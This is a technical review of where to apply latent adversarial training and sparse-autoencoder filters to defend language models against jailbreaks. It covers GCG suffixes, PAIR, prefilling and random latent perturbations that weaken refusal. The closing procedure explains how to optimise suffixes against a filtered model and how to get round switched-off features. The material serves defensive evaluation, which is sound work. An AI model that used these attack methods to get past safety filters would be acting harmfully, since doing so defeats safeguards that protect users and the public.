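Trying every layer takes a lot of compute, so a rule for choosing one in advance would be useful. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), defines the quantities and the rule.

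The account starts from the manifold conjecture, which is that ordinary inputs occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer itself, which may have 768. This surface is called the data manifold. A model learns how to behave on it, but the model's behaviour elsewhere is undefined. Adversarial examples can lie on or off the manifold. Altinisik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training on off-manifold examples mainly improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples mainly improves accuracy on new clean data.

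To tell the two apart, they approximate the manifold by a flat subspace. They normalise a layer's activations, find the directions along which these vary most, and keep the smallest number $k$ of directions that reconstructs the clean data with a total error of at most $\gamma$. If $U_k$ contains those directions as columns and $z$ is the normalised activation of an adversarial example, then its projection error is

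$$e = z - U_k U_k^\top z .$$

The example is off-manifold if the length of the error $e$ exceeds $\gamma$. Suppose clean activations in two dimensions all lie on the horizontal axis. Moving one by 0.3 along the axis gives an error of zero, while moving it by 0.3 vertically gives an error of length 0.3.

They estimate the intrinsic dimension itself with a method called two-nearest-neighbours. For each activation, it takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other activation and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. In a space of dimension $I$, these ratios follow the density

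$$p(\mu \mid I) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1 .$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/I}$, which is 2 on a line but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the two nearest neighbours are usually almost equally far away. The maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ measured ratios is $I = n / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$. Dividing the estimate by the layer's width gives the normalised intrinsic dimension.

The two quantities are linked because a lower-dimensional manifold has more directions leading off it. For a flat manifold of dimension $I$ in a layer of width $d$, a random perturbation has on average a share $1 - I/d$ of its squared length off the manifold. This argument is weak by itself, since in a layer of width 768, lowering the dimension from 30 to 10 raises that share only from 96% to 99%. But adversarial perturbations aren't random, so the case for this link rests on measurements rather than on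 the formula.

Altinisik and colleagues measured the normalised dimension and the projection error of adversarial examples in eight models. In the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the dimension fell with depth and the error rose. In three image models (ViT, DeiT and the convolutional VGG-13) and three decoders (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B), the dimension rose with depth and the error fell. They report a strong correlation between dimension and projection error, with very few exceptions.

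However, the two methods don't describe quite the same surface. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the smallest flat subspace containing it has two dimensions. The circle's centre lies in that subspace, so its projection error is zero even though it is off the circle. Similarly, if a layer's manifold is strongly curved, adversarial examples could be far from it and still have a low projection error.

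### The layer the rule selects

The rule picks the latest layer whose intrinsic dimension is no higher than that of any earlier layer:

$$l^* = \max\{\, l : I_l \le I_i \text{ for all } i < l \,\}.$$

The selection rule picks the layer with the lowest estimate, so if the estimates for five layers are 20, 15, 18, 12 and 14, it picks layer 4. If two layers tie for the lowest, it picks the later one, where training takes less compute. Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training (SMAAT) then trains at the chosen layer.

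The rule consistently selected the last layer for BERT and RoBERTa. For image models and decoders, it selected the first, which makes SMAAT the same as standard adversarial training. Altinisik and colleagues use this difference to explain why standard adversarial training affects the two groups differently. For example, it raises the robustness of image models on CIFAR-10 by about 40% and lowers their clean accuracy by 8%. Encoders gain only about 10% in robustness on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, but their clean accuracy rises by 1%. Altinisik and colleagues' explanation is that a first-layer perturbation is mostly off-manifold in an image model and mostly on-manifold in an encoder.

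A mismatch between the changes made in training and those made in attacks could explain part of the gap more simply. With images, both change pixels slightly. With text, standard adversarial training usually moves the embeddings by small amounts, whereas attackers replace whole words. The explanation based on dimension would gain support if training at successive layers of one encoder improved robustness in the order that intrinsic dimension predicts. In conference slides on the 2025 paper, Altinisik and colleagues summarise a layer-wise analysis of Llama-2, BERT and VGG as showing this pattern, with lower dimension going with better robustness and higher dimension with better accuracy on clean data.

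The 2024 version reports these gains in robustness from SMAAT on three text classification datasets:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| IMDb film reviews | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 28.8% | 19.0% |

Filters trained with SMAAT also recognised 97–100% of harmful prompts produced by GCG. Retrievers, which find documents for a language model to use, were over 80% robust to planted malicious documents when trained with SMAAT. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of standard training. These results are useful for encoders, but they don't show that low intrinsic dimension caused the gains. Pushing the classes apart just before the classifier might help an encoder whatever the dimension of its last layer.

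The two versions of the SMAAT paper report different savings in GPU time. According to the first, SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. According to the 2025 abstract, it cuts GPU time by 25–33%, which would leave 67–75%. A rough count fits the first claim better. With three PGD steps in a 12-layer encoder, standard adversarial training takes $3 \times 12 + 12 = 48$ layer passes per update, and perturbing only the last layer takes $3 + 12 = 15$, or 31% as many. Even with a single PGD step, the same count gives a saving of 46%. The smaller saving could still be correct if the 2025 comparison used a faster baseline, so it is the safer estimate for planning a training run.

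### Perturbing decoders in practice

In the 2024 version, the dimension of decoders was lowest in the first layer, while the 2025 abstract refers less specifically to "earlier layers". Two sets of experiments on decoders provide a partial test of this prediction.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. They optimised the four perturbations together but limited the length of each separately. They say that perturbing several layers "typically yielded better results" than perturbing one, and that they chose four evenly spaced layers after trying alternatives.

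Part of the advantage of perturbing four layers instead of one may come from a larger total perturbation. If the perturbation at each layer can have length up to $\varepsilon$, the combined length can reach $\sqrt{4\varepsilon^2} = 2\varepsilon$. A fairer comparison would either limit each of the four layers to $\varepsilon/2$ or allow $2\varepsilon$ at the single layer, with limits relative to the activation norm at each depth.

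The jailbreak experiments also perturbed the embeddings, so they don't test the hidden layers alone. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
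|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The original model scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 63.9% after refusal training and 61.3% after training with perturbations. Training with perturbations also took nine times as much computation as refusal training. It combined both kinds of perturbation, so the table can't show which of them helped. In Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding perturbations alone, and found that also perturbing the four hidden layers gave the best average robustness. This counts against a strict form of the prediction, in which perturbing the first layer would be enough, but it doesn't show whether layers 24 and 30 contributed anything beyond layer 8.

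Perturbing hidden layers also changes how the model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared Llama-2-7B's activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference in two main directions more than ordinary safety training or adversarial training on embeddings did. This concentration may not make a model safer, since an attacker who can edit activations would have fewer directions to remove.

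In the second set of experiments, He and colleagues varied the layer directly. They turned three decoders into classifiers of IMDb film reviews and swept over layers and perturbation sizes. The table shows the best setting for each model and how often GCG then fooled it. The last column is for a method that perturbs only the embeddings.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Best $\varepsilon$ | No defence | Perturbing the best layer | Perturbing embeddings |
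|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 1.0 | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 8 | 1.5 | 99% | 10% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 4 | 0.5 | 97% | 14% | 19% |

All three best layers are in the first quarter of the model, which fits the looser prediction, though none is the first layer. But He and colleagues report only the best settings, not which other layers they tried or how much worse those did, so layer 4 may have outperformed layer 12 by 30 points or by one. They tested each model on 100 reviews, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

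Comparing the two defended columns doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The method that perturbs hidden activations updated every weight, while the one that perturbs embeddings trained small add-on matrices on a version of the model compressed to 4 bits. Only the gap for Qwen is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the difference in training could explain it. Running the first method with $l = 0$, still updating every weight, would show whether perturbing layer 4 works better than perturbing the embeddings.

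Other settings in the same paper suggest that the best layer to perturb depends on the task and on which weights are trainable. He and colleagues also developed a method that needs less compute because it freezes the model and trains a small correction at one layer. With this method, they chose to perturb Pythia-1.4B at layer 4 for film reviews, layer 12 for spam detection and layer 18 for PasswordMatch. For Qwen on film reviews, they chose layer 18 with this method, but layer 8 from the sweep for full training. If intrinsic dimension alone determined the best layer, changing which weights are trainable shouldn't move it.

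The correction can be applied at the perturbed layer or any later one. In Pythia, GCG succeeded much more often when the correction was late than when it was early or in the middle, though clean accuracy was high at all three depths. He and colleagues suggest that by the late layers the perturbation has spread too far for a small correction to remove. With the correction at layer 12, extending it from the last token to the last 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%. Correcting only the last token leaves the other suffix tokens perturbed, and later layers can still take information from them through attention. Someone comparing depths should therefore correct the same token positions at every layer, or the comparison may partly measure how much of the suffix each defence covers.

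Early and middle layers were also more important for generating the training attacks. To save computation, He and colleagues ran PGD on a copy of the model after removing the 25% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest activation times gradient, most of which were in later layers. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 33% of the time, compared with 26% when PGD used the complete model. When they removed neurons at random instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time. PGD could therefore still find useful perturbations without much of the later layers' feed-forward computation. The experiment used one small classifier, and it concerns how to build training attacks rather than which layers real attacks exploit.

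### Layers where perturbations weaken refusal

Another way to choose a layer is to perturb each one in a finished chatbot, then train at the layer where refusal fails most often. Gu, Huang and colleagues did this on 12 models, with 100 harmful requests for each, in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025). They perturbed one layer at a time by adding a random vector to its activation before each token was generated, and used another language model to judge whether the answer was unsafe.

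Gu and colleagues rescaled each random vector so that its coordinates had the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the activation's. The squared length of a vector with $d$ coordinates is $d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so the added vector was exactly as long as the activation. If the two are roughly at right angles, the addition turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The matching makes the layers comparable in relative terms, but the perturbations are large, although the paper describes them as small. They are five times the relative strength that Raj used for steering.

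For 96% of the requests, random vectors in at least one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers made the model give an unsafe answer. The most effective single layer produced unsafe answers to 41%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89% and 45%. When Gu and colleagues instead used the gradient to find a direction that made a harmful opening more likely, the most effective single layer reached 82% in Llama and 74% in Qwen. Random perturbations can therefore weaken refusal, but optimised ones do so more often.

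They collected 4,862 successful random attacks from eight models into a benchmark called ASABench, and used 60% of it for training and 40% for testing. These are the layers with the highest success rates in the test set, apparently numbered from 0:

| Model | Layers | Most fragile layer, base model | Most fragile layer, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 17 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 27 | 14 |
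| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 23 | 17 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the most fragile layer is between a third of the way up and just past the middle. It is later in each base model than in its instruction-tuned counterpart, though three pairs are too few to establish a rule. The exact layer numbers are also uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 35% at layer 17 and at the layers on either side. On the original requests, this model's highest success rate was 42%, 56% or 65% when only the random seed changed.

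The judge's scoring could also hide fragility in the early layers, because the judge was instructed to count nonsensical answers as safe. If a large perturbation in an early layer ruins the text, the answer gets the same score as a successful refusal. Measuring how often the model's answers stay coherent when each layer is perturbed would separate the two.

Gu and colleagues then tried to repair the fragile layers with layer-wise adversarial patch training. For each training example, they added a random vector at the layer where the attack had succeeded and trained the model to give its original safe answer. Despite the method's name, the vector isn't optimised, so there is no inner maximisation. The perturbed layer also varies between examples, because the attacks succeeded at many depths. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the original ones, giving the new weights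 as much influence as possible without lowering accuracy on a common-sense benchmark by more than five points.

| Instruction-tuned model | Influence of new weights | Success at most fragile layer, before | Success at most fragile layer, after | School mathematics, before | School mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 60% | 28% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 36% | 13% | 91% | 87% |
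| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 35% | 30% | 82% | 79% |

Adversarial training may have made Llama-3.1-8B only slightly more robust because averaging the weights removed most of the training's effect. Giving the new weights more influence would have reduced accuracy too much. In the other two models, attack success also fell at the neighbouring layers, and the most fragile layer moved from 9 to 7 in Llama and from 14 to 19 in Qwen.

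The repair carried over to other collections of harmful requests much better for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct than for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen, but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama. On AdvBench requests not used in training, it fell from 7.4% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 45.5% to 44.5% for Llama.

Training and the ASABench test both use random vectors, so the gains on ASABench may not extend to optimised perturbations or to jailbreaks written as text. Gu and colleagues also don't compare their choice of layers with spreading perturbations evenly over all layers. If that worked equally well, there would be no need to find the fragile layers first.

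## Choosing where to insert a sparse filter

A defender can insert a filter at one layer of a model without retraining it. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have published for many open models, can serve as such filters. Ahson Saiyed, Sabrina Sadiekh and Chirag Agarwal tested such filters at several depths in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They recommend early or intermediate layers, but their results depend at least as much on the autoencoder and the attack as on the layer.

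### How the filter works

An autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, typically 16 times as long, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature strengths, so only a few features are active at any position.

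The filtered model runs normally up to the chosen layer, then passes the reconstruction $\hat h$ to the next layer instead of the activation $h$. This discards the reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$. For example, if an activation is $(3, 2, 0.4)$ and the autoencoder has no feature for the third coordinate, later layers receive $(3, 2, 0)$. Removing the 0.4 stops any attack that depended on it, but also disrupts ordinary computations that used it.

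### Transferred suffixes at each layer

Saiyed and colleagues optimised 20-token suffixes with 500 steps of GCG on each original model, using about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench. They then replayed the suffixes with a filter at different depths. They also optimised suffixes on the filtered model and replayed them on the original. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The prompt counts are converted from the percentages.

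| Filter at layer | Original to filtered | Successes, of about 218 | Filtered to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 169 | |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 8 | 15.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 30 | 30.5% |
| 30 | 8.1% | 18 | 40.6% |
| 35 | 51.4% | 112 | 53.2% |

The experiments tested a sparse filter at seven depths in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers). The table shows only transfer from the original to the filtered model. The Qwen percentages are all consistent with a total of 136 prompts, but not with 218.

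| Filter at layer | Llama | Successes, of 218 | Qwen | Successes, of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 108 | 58.8% | 80 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1 | 31.6% | 43 |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9% | 2 | 11.0% | 15 |
| 15 | 0.5% | 1 | 16.2% | 22 |
| 19 | 0.5% | 1 | 32.4% | 44 |
| 23 | 7.3% | 16 | 59.6% | 81 |
| 27 | 6.0% | 13 | 53.7% | 73 |

Saiyed and colleagues call layer 7 the best for Llama, but it beat three other layers by a single prompt and layer 11 by two. If two successes fell at random on layers 7 and 11, both would land on the same layer half the time. Zero successes in 218 attempts also don't mean that the true rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval runs up to the value of $p$ for which

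$$(1-p)^{218} = 0.025,$$

which is 1.7%. For two successes, the interval is 0.1% to 3.3%. These prompts can't put Llama's layers 3 to 19 in any order.

The increase in successful attacks after layer 19 is real, at least for these particular autoencoders. Filters at layers 3 to 19 let through 5 of 1,090 attempts, while those at layers 23 and 27 let through 29 of 436. But even the filter at layer 27 stopped most of the suffixes that had worked on the original Llama. The paper's description of late layers as "largely ineffective" therefore fits Llama much less well than it fits Gemma and Qwen, where the Qwen filter at layer 23 stopped nothing.

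The best layer is clearest in Qwen, where the interval for zero successes in 136 has an upper bound of 2.7%, well below the 11.0% at layer 11. In Gemma, layer 5 is clearly better than layer 20, but its advantage over layer 10 could be due to chance, and so could the dip from layer 20 to layer 30.

The best relative depth also differs between the models. Gemma's best position, layer 5, is a little over a tenth of the way up, and a filter there let through 0.9% of attacks. At about the same relative depth in Qwen, layer 3, the filter let through 31.6%, which is about the same protection as a filter at layer 19.

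### Plain requests can work better than old suffixes

With the filter at Gemma's layer 5, 12.2% of harmful requests (about 27 prompts) succeeded without any suffix, but only two succeeded with a transferred suffix. Since the suffix made requests less likely to succeed, an attacker would leave it out. The success rate of the best attack at layer 5 is therefore at least 12.2%, close to the 13.9% at layer 20.

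The same thing happened in Llama at layer 27, where 23.9% of plain requests succeeded but only 6.0% succeeded with a transferred suffix. A low score in the layer tables can therefore mean that the suffix backfired, not that the model refuses more reliably. Saiyed and colleagues don't report plain-request rates for the other layers in these comparisons, so we can't correct the rest of the tables for this effect.

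They treat the 12.2% and 23.9% as signs that filters at those depths disturb normal behaviour. Gemma's 12.2% is a decrease, not an increase as they describe it, because the original model complied with 29.6% of plain requests. It is high only compared with the 1.8% they measured with a filter at layer 19 in their main experiments. Llama's rate rose from 18.8% (41 prompts) in the original model to 23.9% (52 prompts) with a filter at layer 27, a difference that chance could easily explain.

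Neither number measures how well the filtered model handles harmless tasks, and the paper has no such benchmark. This gap is serious because a model that writes nonsense can't give a harmful answer. In an extreme example from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), the defence gave Gemma-2-9B a safety score of 98.9% and a fluency score of zero when there was no limit on the loss of ability.

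Saiyed and colleagues may have encountered this problem when they tested 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts. With the filter, the share of answers that HarmBench's classifier classified as harmful fell from 23.2% to 16.0%, but the share with no recognisable refusal hardly changed, from 96.0% to 96.9%. The filtered models may have given vaguer or less competent answers rather than refusing more often. The confidence intervals for the two harmfulness rates overlap, so the fall itself is uncertain.

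### The autoencoder can matter more than the layer

Saiyed and colleagues used two autoencoders at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B against the same type of attack. The one in their main experiments has about 65,000 features and let through 22.5% of transferred suffixes (49 of 218). The one in their layer comparison, which comes from another collection and has about 131,000 features, let through one suffix. The gap between these two results is three times as large as the gap between the best and worst layers in the Llama table.

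The comparison has only one autoencoder per layer, so it can't separate the effect of depth from differences between the autoencoders. Qwen's poor result at layer 3, for instance, might be due to the layer itself or to a poor autoencoder.

The choice of autoencoder probably also explains an apparent contradiction elsewhere in the paper. To see whether longer attacks would defeat the filter, Saiyed and colleagues compared 500 and 1,500 steps of GCG on 50 prompts. In Llama, suffixes from the original model succeeded 34% of the time (17 of 50 prompts) after either number of steps, but the layer table lists only one success in all 218 prompts. If the 50 prompts came from the same set, this test must have used a different autoencoder from the one in the layer table.

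The paper doesn't name the autoencoder used in this check, but the main one fits the results better. Its overall rate of 22.5% would give about 11 successes in 50 prompts. The check's reverse transfer rate of 24% is also closer to the main autoencoder's 26.1% than to the other's 35.9%. The check still had 17 successes rather than 11, so its 50 prompts may have been easier to jailbreak than average.

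Sparsity has a large effect too. Saiyed and colleagues kept the filter at layer 20 in Gemma and varied the average number of active features.

| Active features | Original to filtered | Successes, of about 218 | Filtered to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% | 2 | 26.0% |
| 36 | 3.2% | 7 | 18.1% |
| 68 | 14.4% | 31 | 28.8% |
| 138 | 15.6% | 34 | 35.8% |
| 310 | 21.2% | 46 | 43.8% |

With only 11 active features, layer 20 does as well as layer 5 did in the layer comparison. The trend in Llama was in the same direction but was based on very few prompts. Keeping 32 or 64 features let one attack through, and keeping 128 or 256 let five through.

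The layer comparison used the same sparsity at every layer, but that doesn't make the filters equally disruptive. If it takes more features to describe activations at layer 20 than at layer 5, keeping only 68 will lose more information at layer 20. The paper doesn't report the reconstruction error at each layer. The layers could rank differently if the filters were compared at equal loss of ordinary performance.

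### What happens when the attacker knows about the filter

The layer tables cover only transferred suffixes, so they don't test the backpropagation argument, which concerns an attacker who follows gradients through the filter. Saiyed and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on filtered models only in their main experiments, which placed the filter at one layer per model.

| Model and filter layer | Original model, GCG | Filtered, plain request | Filtered, transferred suffix | Filtered, suffix optimised on it |
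|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 19 | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 34 | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 19 | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 50 | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 16 | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

In Gemma-2-9B, suffixes optimised against the filtered model succeeded about four times as often as transferred ones. In both Llama models, they succeeded less often than either transferred suffixes or no suffix. An optimised suffix shouldn't do worse than no suffix, so GCG probably failed to find the suffixes that would have worked.

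Even against the most successful of the three attacks on each filtered model, the filter cut attack success by 45–70%. Some of that reduction may come from the filter making the model less capable, and a better attack could shrink it further. This is still useful protection from a component that requires no retraining.

The protection could come from gradient masking even though the filter is differentiable and the attacker has full access to its gradients. Saiyed and colleagues argue that these two facts rule masking out, but the gradient can miss features that a small change would switch on. Suppose the encoder computes $-0.1$ for a feature before applying ReLU. The feature is off and its gradient is zero, even though raising that number by 0.2 would switch it on. With 68 of 16,000 features active, the gradient contains no information about the effect of switching on any of the others.

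The Gemma filters probably aren't differentiable everywhere. Assogba and colleagues used autoencoders from the same Gemma collection and list them as JumpReLU models. These models output zero until a feature's value reaches a threshold, then output the full value above it, and the jump can't be predicted from the gradient.

Saiyed and colleagues' measurements during the attacks are also what one would expect from obstructed gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, the filter raised the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps from 0.50 to 0.80 and the attack's loss from 0.82 to 1.08. In Gemma-2-9B, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and loss from 0.38 to 0.61. They interpret this as the optimiser stagnating because the filter confines the gradient to fewer directions. But the number of effective directions fell only slightly in Llama, from 1.88 to 1.72, and didn't change significantly in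 Gemma. The attack stagnated in both models, so the loss of directions can't be the whole explanation.

An attack that doesn't use gradients is a good way to check for gradient masking. BEAST, which builds a suffix by searching over likely next tokens, had a median success rate of 19.35% on the original models and 9.7% on the filtered ones. This suggests that the filter does more than hide gradients. However, BEAST was a weak attack here. Its suffixes did no better than plain requests on five of the six original models, so a stronger gradient-free attack might still get past the filter.

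The comparison of 500 and 1,500 steps doesn't establish how well the filter withstands longer optimisation. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that longer optimisation doesn't easily get past it, because suffixes from the original model did no better after more steps, but those suffixes were optimised without the filter. Suffixes optimised on the filtered Llama did improve with more steps. When replayed on the original model, they succeeded 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500, so GCG had clearly not finished after 500. The paper doesn't report how often the longer attack succeeded on the filtered model.

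For Gemma and Llama, the layer comparison also doesn't report how often suffixes optimised on a filtered model jailbreak that same model. This rate would be the best single piece of evidence about Llama's layer 11. With the filter at that layer, GCG found suffixes that jailbroke the original model 45.9% of the time, nearly as often as suffixes optimised on the original directly (49.5%), so the filter evidently didn't stop GCG from finding strong suffixes. For Qwen, the paper reports the rate only at layer 19, where the direct attack succeeded 38.2% of the time and the transferred attack 32.4%.

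An attacker may also be able to target the autoencoder itself. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to the input could usually change which concepts an autoencoder appeared to detect, with little effect on the model's own activations. They were trying to mislead someone monitoring the features rather than jailbreak the model. But in a filtered model, later layers receive only what the features encode, so an attacker could gain more by controlling them.

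Saiyed and colleagues also propose that suffixes transfer between models because optimised suffixes converge on a shared set of features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features that two suffixes activated overlapped by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for a suffix and random text. But two random texts overlapped by 0.33. Suffixes and random texts activate different features, but suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are, so the measurement provides little evidence that optimisation makes suffixes converge.

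### Sparse steering in the middle layers

Assogba and colleagues also use pretrained autoencoders against jailbreaks, but at middle layers and with a different method, CC-Delta. It compares a harmful request by itself with the same request inside a jailbreak template, using only the request's tokens. It then finds the features whose strength the template consistently changes and shifts them back while the model is running.

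The method then adds the reconstruction error back to the activation, so nothing is lost. For fixed settings, the whole operation reduces to

$$\tilde h = h + v,$$

where $v$ is the same vector for every prompt and position. CC-Delta is therefore a form of steering, and the autoencoder serves only to choose the direction. This also makes it cheap. Adding the vector takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token, whereas running the autoencoder takes about one to two milliseconds.

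The table shows safety scores with CC-Delta, without it, and with a conventional steering vector at the same layer. A safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness that two automatic judges assigned to the answers. The settings are the safest that lowered MMLU, fluency and instruction following by no more than 10 points each. The last two columns are for PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the target's answers.

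| Model and layer | No defence | CC-Delta | Conventional steering | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 14 | 53.9% | 63.3% | 60.4% | 22.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 56.2% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 19.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 17 | 67.5% | 74.1% | 67.4% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 19 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 36.4% |

The gains are moderate, and PAIR still works most of the time. The defence mainly harms instruction following, which dropped by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU scores dropped by less than 3. Measuring the damage with MMLU alone would therefore understate it.

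Assogba and colleagues tested too few layers to show that middle layers are best. They started from the middle layer because earlier steering research favoured it, and tried only the layers immediately above and below. For Qwen, they had an autoencoder only for layer 19. If "middle" means half the layer count, the best layer in each of the other three models was at the edge of the range they searched, so a layer outside that range might have worked better.

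The results also don't contradict the early-layer results for the filter. The filter may only need to disrupt a string of odd tokens, whereas CC-Delta is meant to restore features that a jailbreak template suppresses, and some of those features may not exist until the model has combined the words of the request. Assogba and colleagues also tested different attacks, using templates and rewritten requests but no GCG suffixes.

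Tests of CC-Delta with 13 autoencoders of different sparsity, all at the same layer in Gemma models, found no consistent relationship between sparsity and the balance of safety and usefulness. In the filter, however, sparser autoencoders stopped more transferred attacks. A likely reason is that the filter discards the reconstruction error, while CC-Delta restores it. If so, much of the filter's protection comes from discarding information, and random noise as large as that error might protect nearly as well.

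### Early repairs in smaller classifiers

*DeepProv* also changes activations without changing the weights, but in non-transformer networks that classify images or detect malware. It identifies neurons that behave differently on clean and attacked inputs and resets them to a typical value for clean inputs. It switches off neurons that are active only under attack.

The paper's conclusion that early repairs work best holds in its small, fully connected networks. In a network trained on handwritten digits, repairing layer 0 raised accuracy under a single-step attack from 5.3% to 63.7%, while repairing layer 1 raised it only to 10.8% and repairing layer 2 only to 9.0%. Repairing all three raised it to 73.1%. In the malware detector Cuckoo-DNN, repairing layer 0 alone raised accuracy under attack to 87.85%, as high as repairing all layers, though accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 10 points.

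ResNet18, which is deeper, gives a different answer. *DeepProv* divides it into seven layers, numbered 0 to 6.

| Attack | No repair | Layer 0 | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.1% | 14.3% | 58.2% (layer 4) | 64.7% |
| PGD | 7.2% | 11.1% | 60.7% (layer 3) | 63.3% |
| APGD-DLR | 3.0% | 3.4% | 25.1% (layer 3) | 26.3% |
| SPSA | 24.0% | 33.9% | 40.1% (layer 1) | 44.2% |
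| Square | 4.1% | 21.5% | 36.1% (layer 3) | 37.6% |
| SIT | 0.8% | 11.8% | 13.3% (layer 2) | 17.7% |

Repairing one layer recovered about 85% of the total gain on average, but this must therefore refer to the best layer for each network and attack, which was often not an early one. In ResNet18, repairing layer 0 recovered only 6% of the total gain against FGSM. But Islam and colleagues scaled down neurons in a vision transformer and found that layer 0 was enough, so network depth alone doesn't explain the difference.

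ResNet18 also needed a separate detector that applied the repair only to inputs it classified as adversarial. The attacks don't appear to have been re-optimised against the repaired networks, so, as with the transferred suffixes, the results show where an existing attack is easiest to disrupt.

### A procedure for choosing the layer

Someone who wants to insert a sparse filter can get a more reliable answer than the published tables provide:

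1. Choose four or five layers spread over the first two thirds of the model, plus one late layer for comparison. Use at least two autoencoders per layer where they exist, trained on the same version of the model that will be deployed.
2. Run each filtered model on harmless tasks before attacking it. Include instruction following, fluency and innocent questions that sound dangerous. Choose the sparsity at each layer so that the loss is about equal, and drop any layer that can't meet the limit.
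3. Test plain harmful requests, suffixes transferred from the original model and jailbreaks in fluent English. Read a sample of the failed attacks to see whether the model refused or just wrote badly.
4. Optimise new suffixes on every filtered model, starting from both random tokens and the suffixes that worked on the original. Continue until the loss stops falling. Then repeat the attack with gradients computed as if the filter weren't there, while still testing each candidate suffix with the filter in place. This gets around features that are switched off.
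5. Score each layer by the attack that succeeds most often.
6. Replace the filter with random noise as large as its reconstruction error at each position. If the noise protects equally well, the autoencoder's features contribute nothing.
7. Repeat the comparison of the leading layers on new prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 15%, one needs about 140 prompts per layer. For 1% and 3%, one needs about 760.

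If the leading layers are still too close to separate, the best choice is the one that does least damage on harmless tasks.
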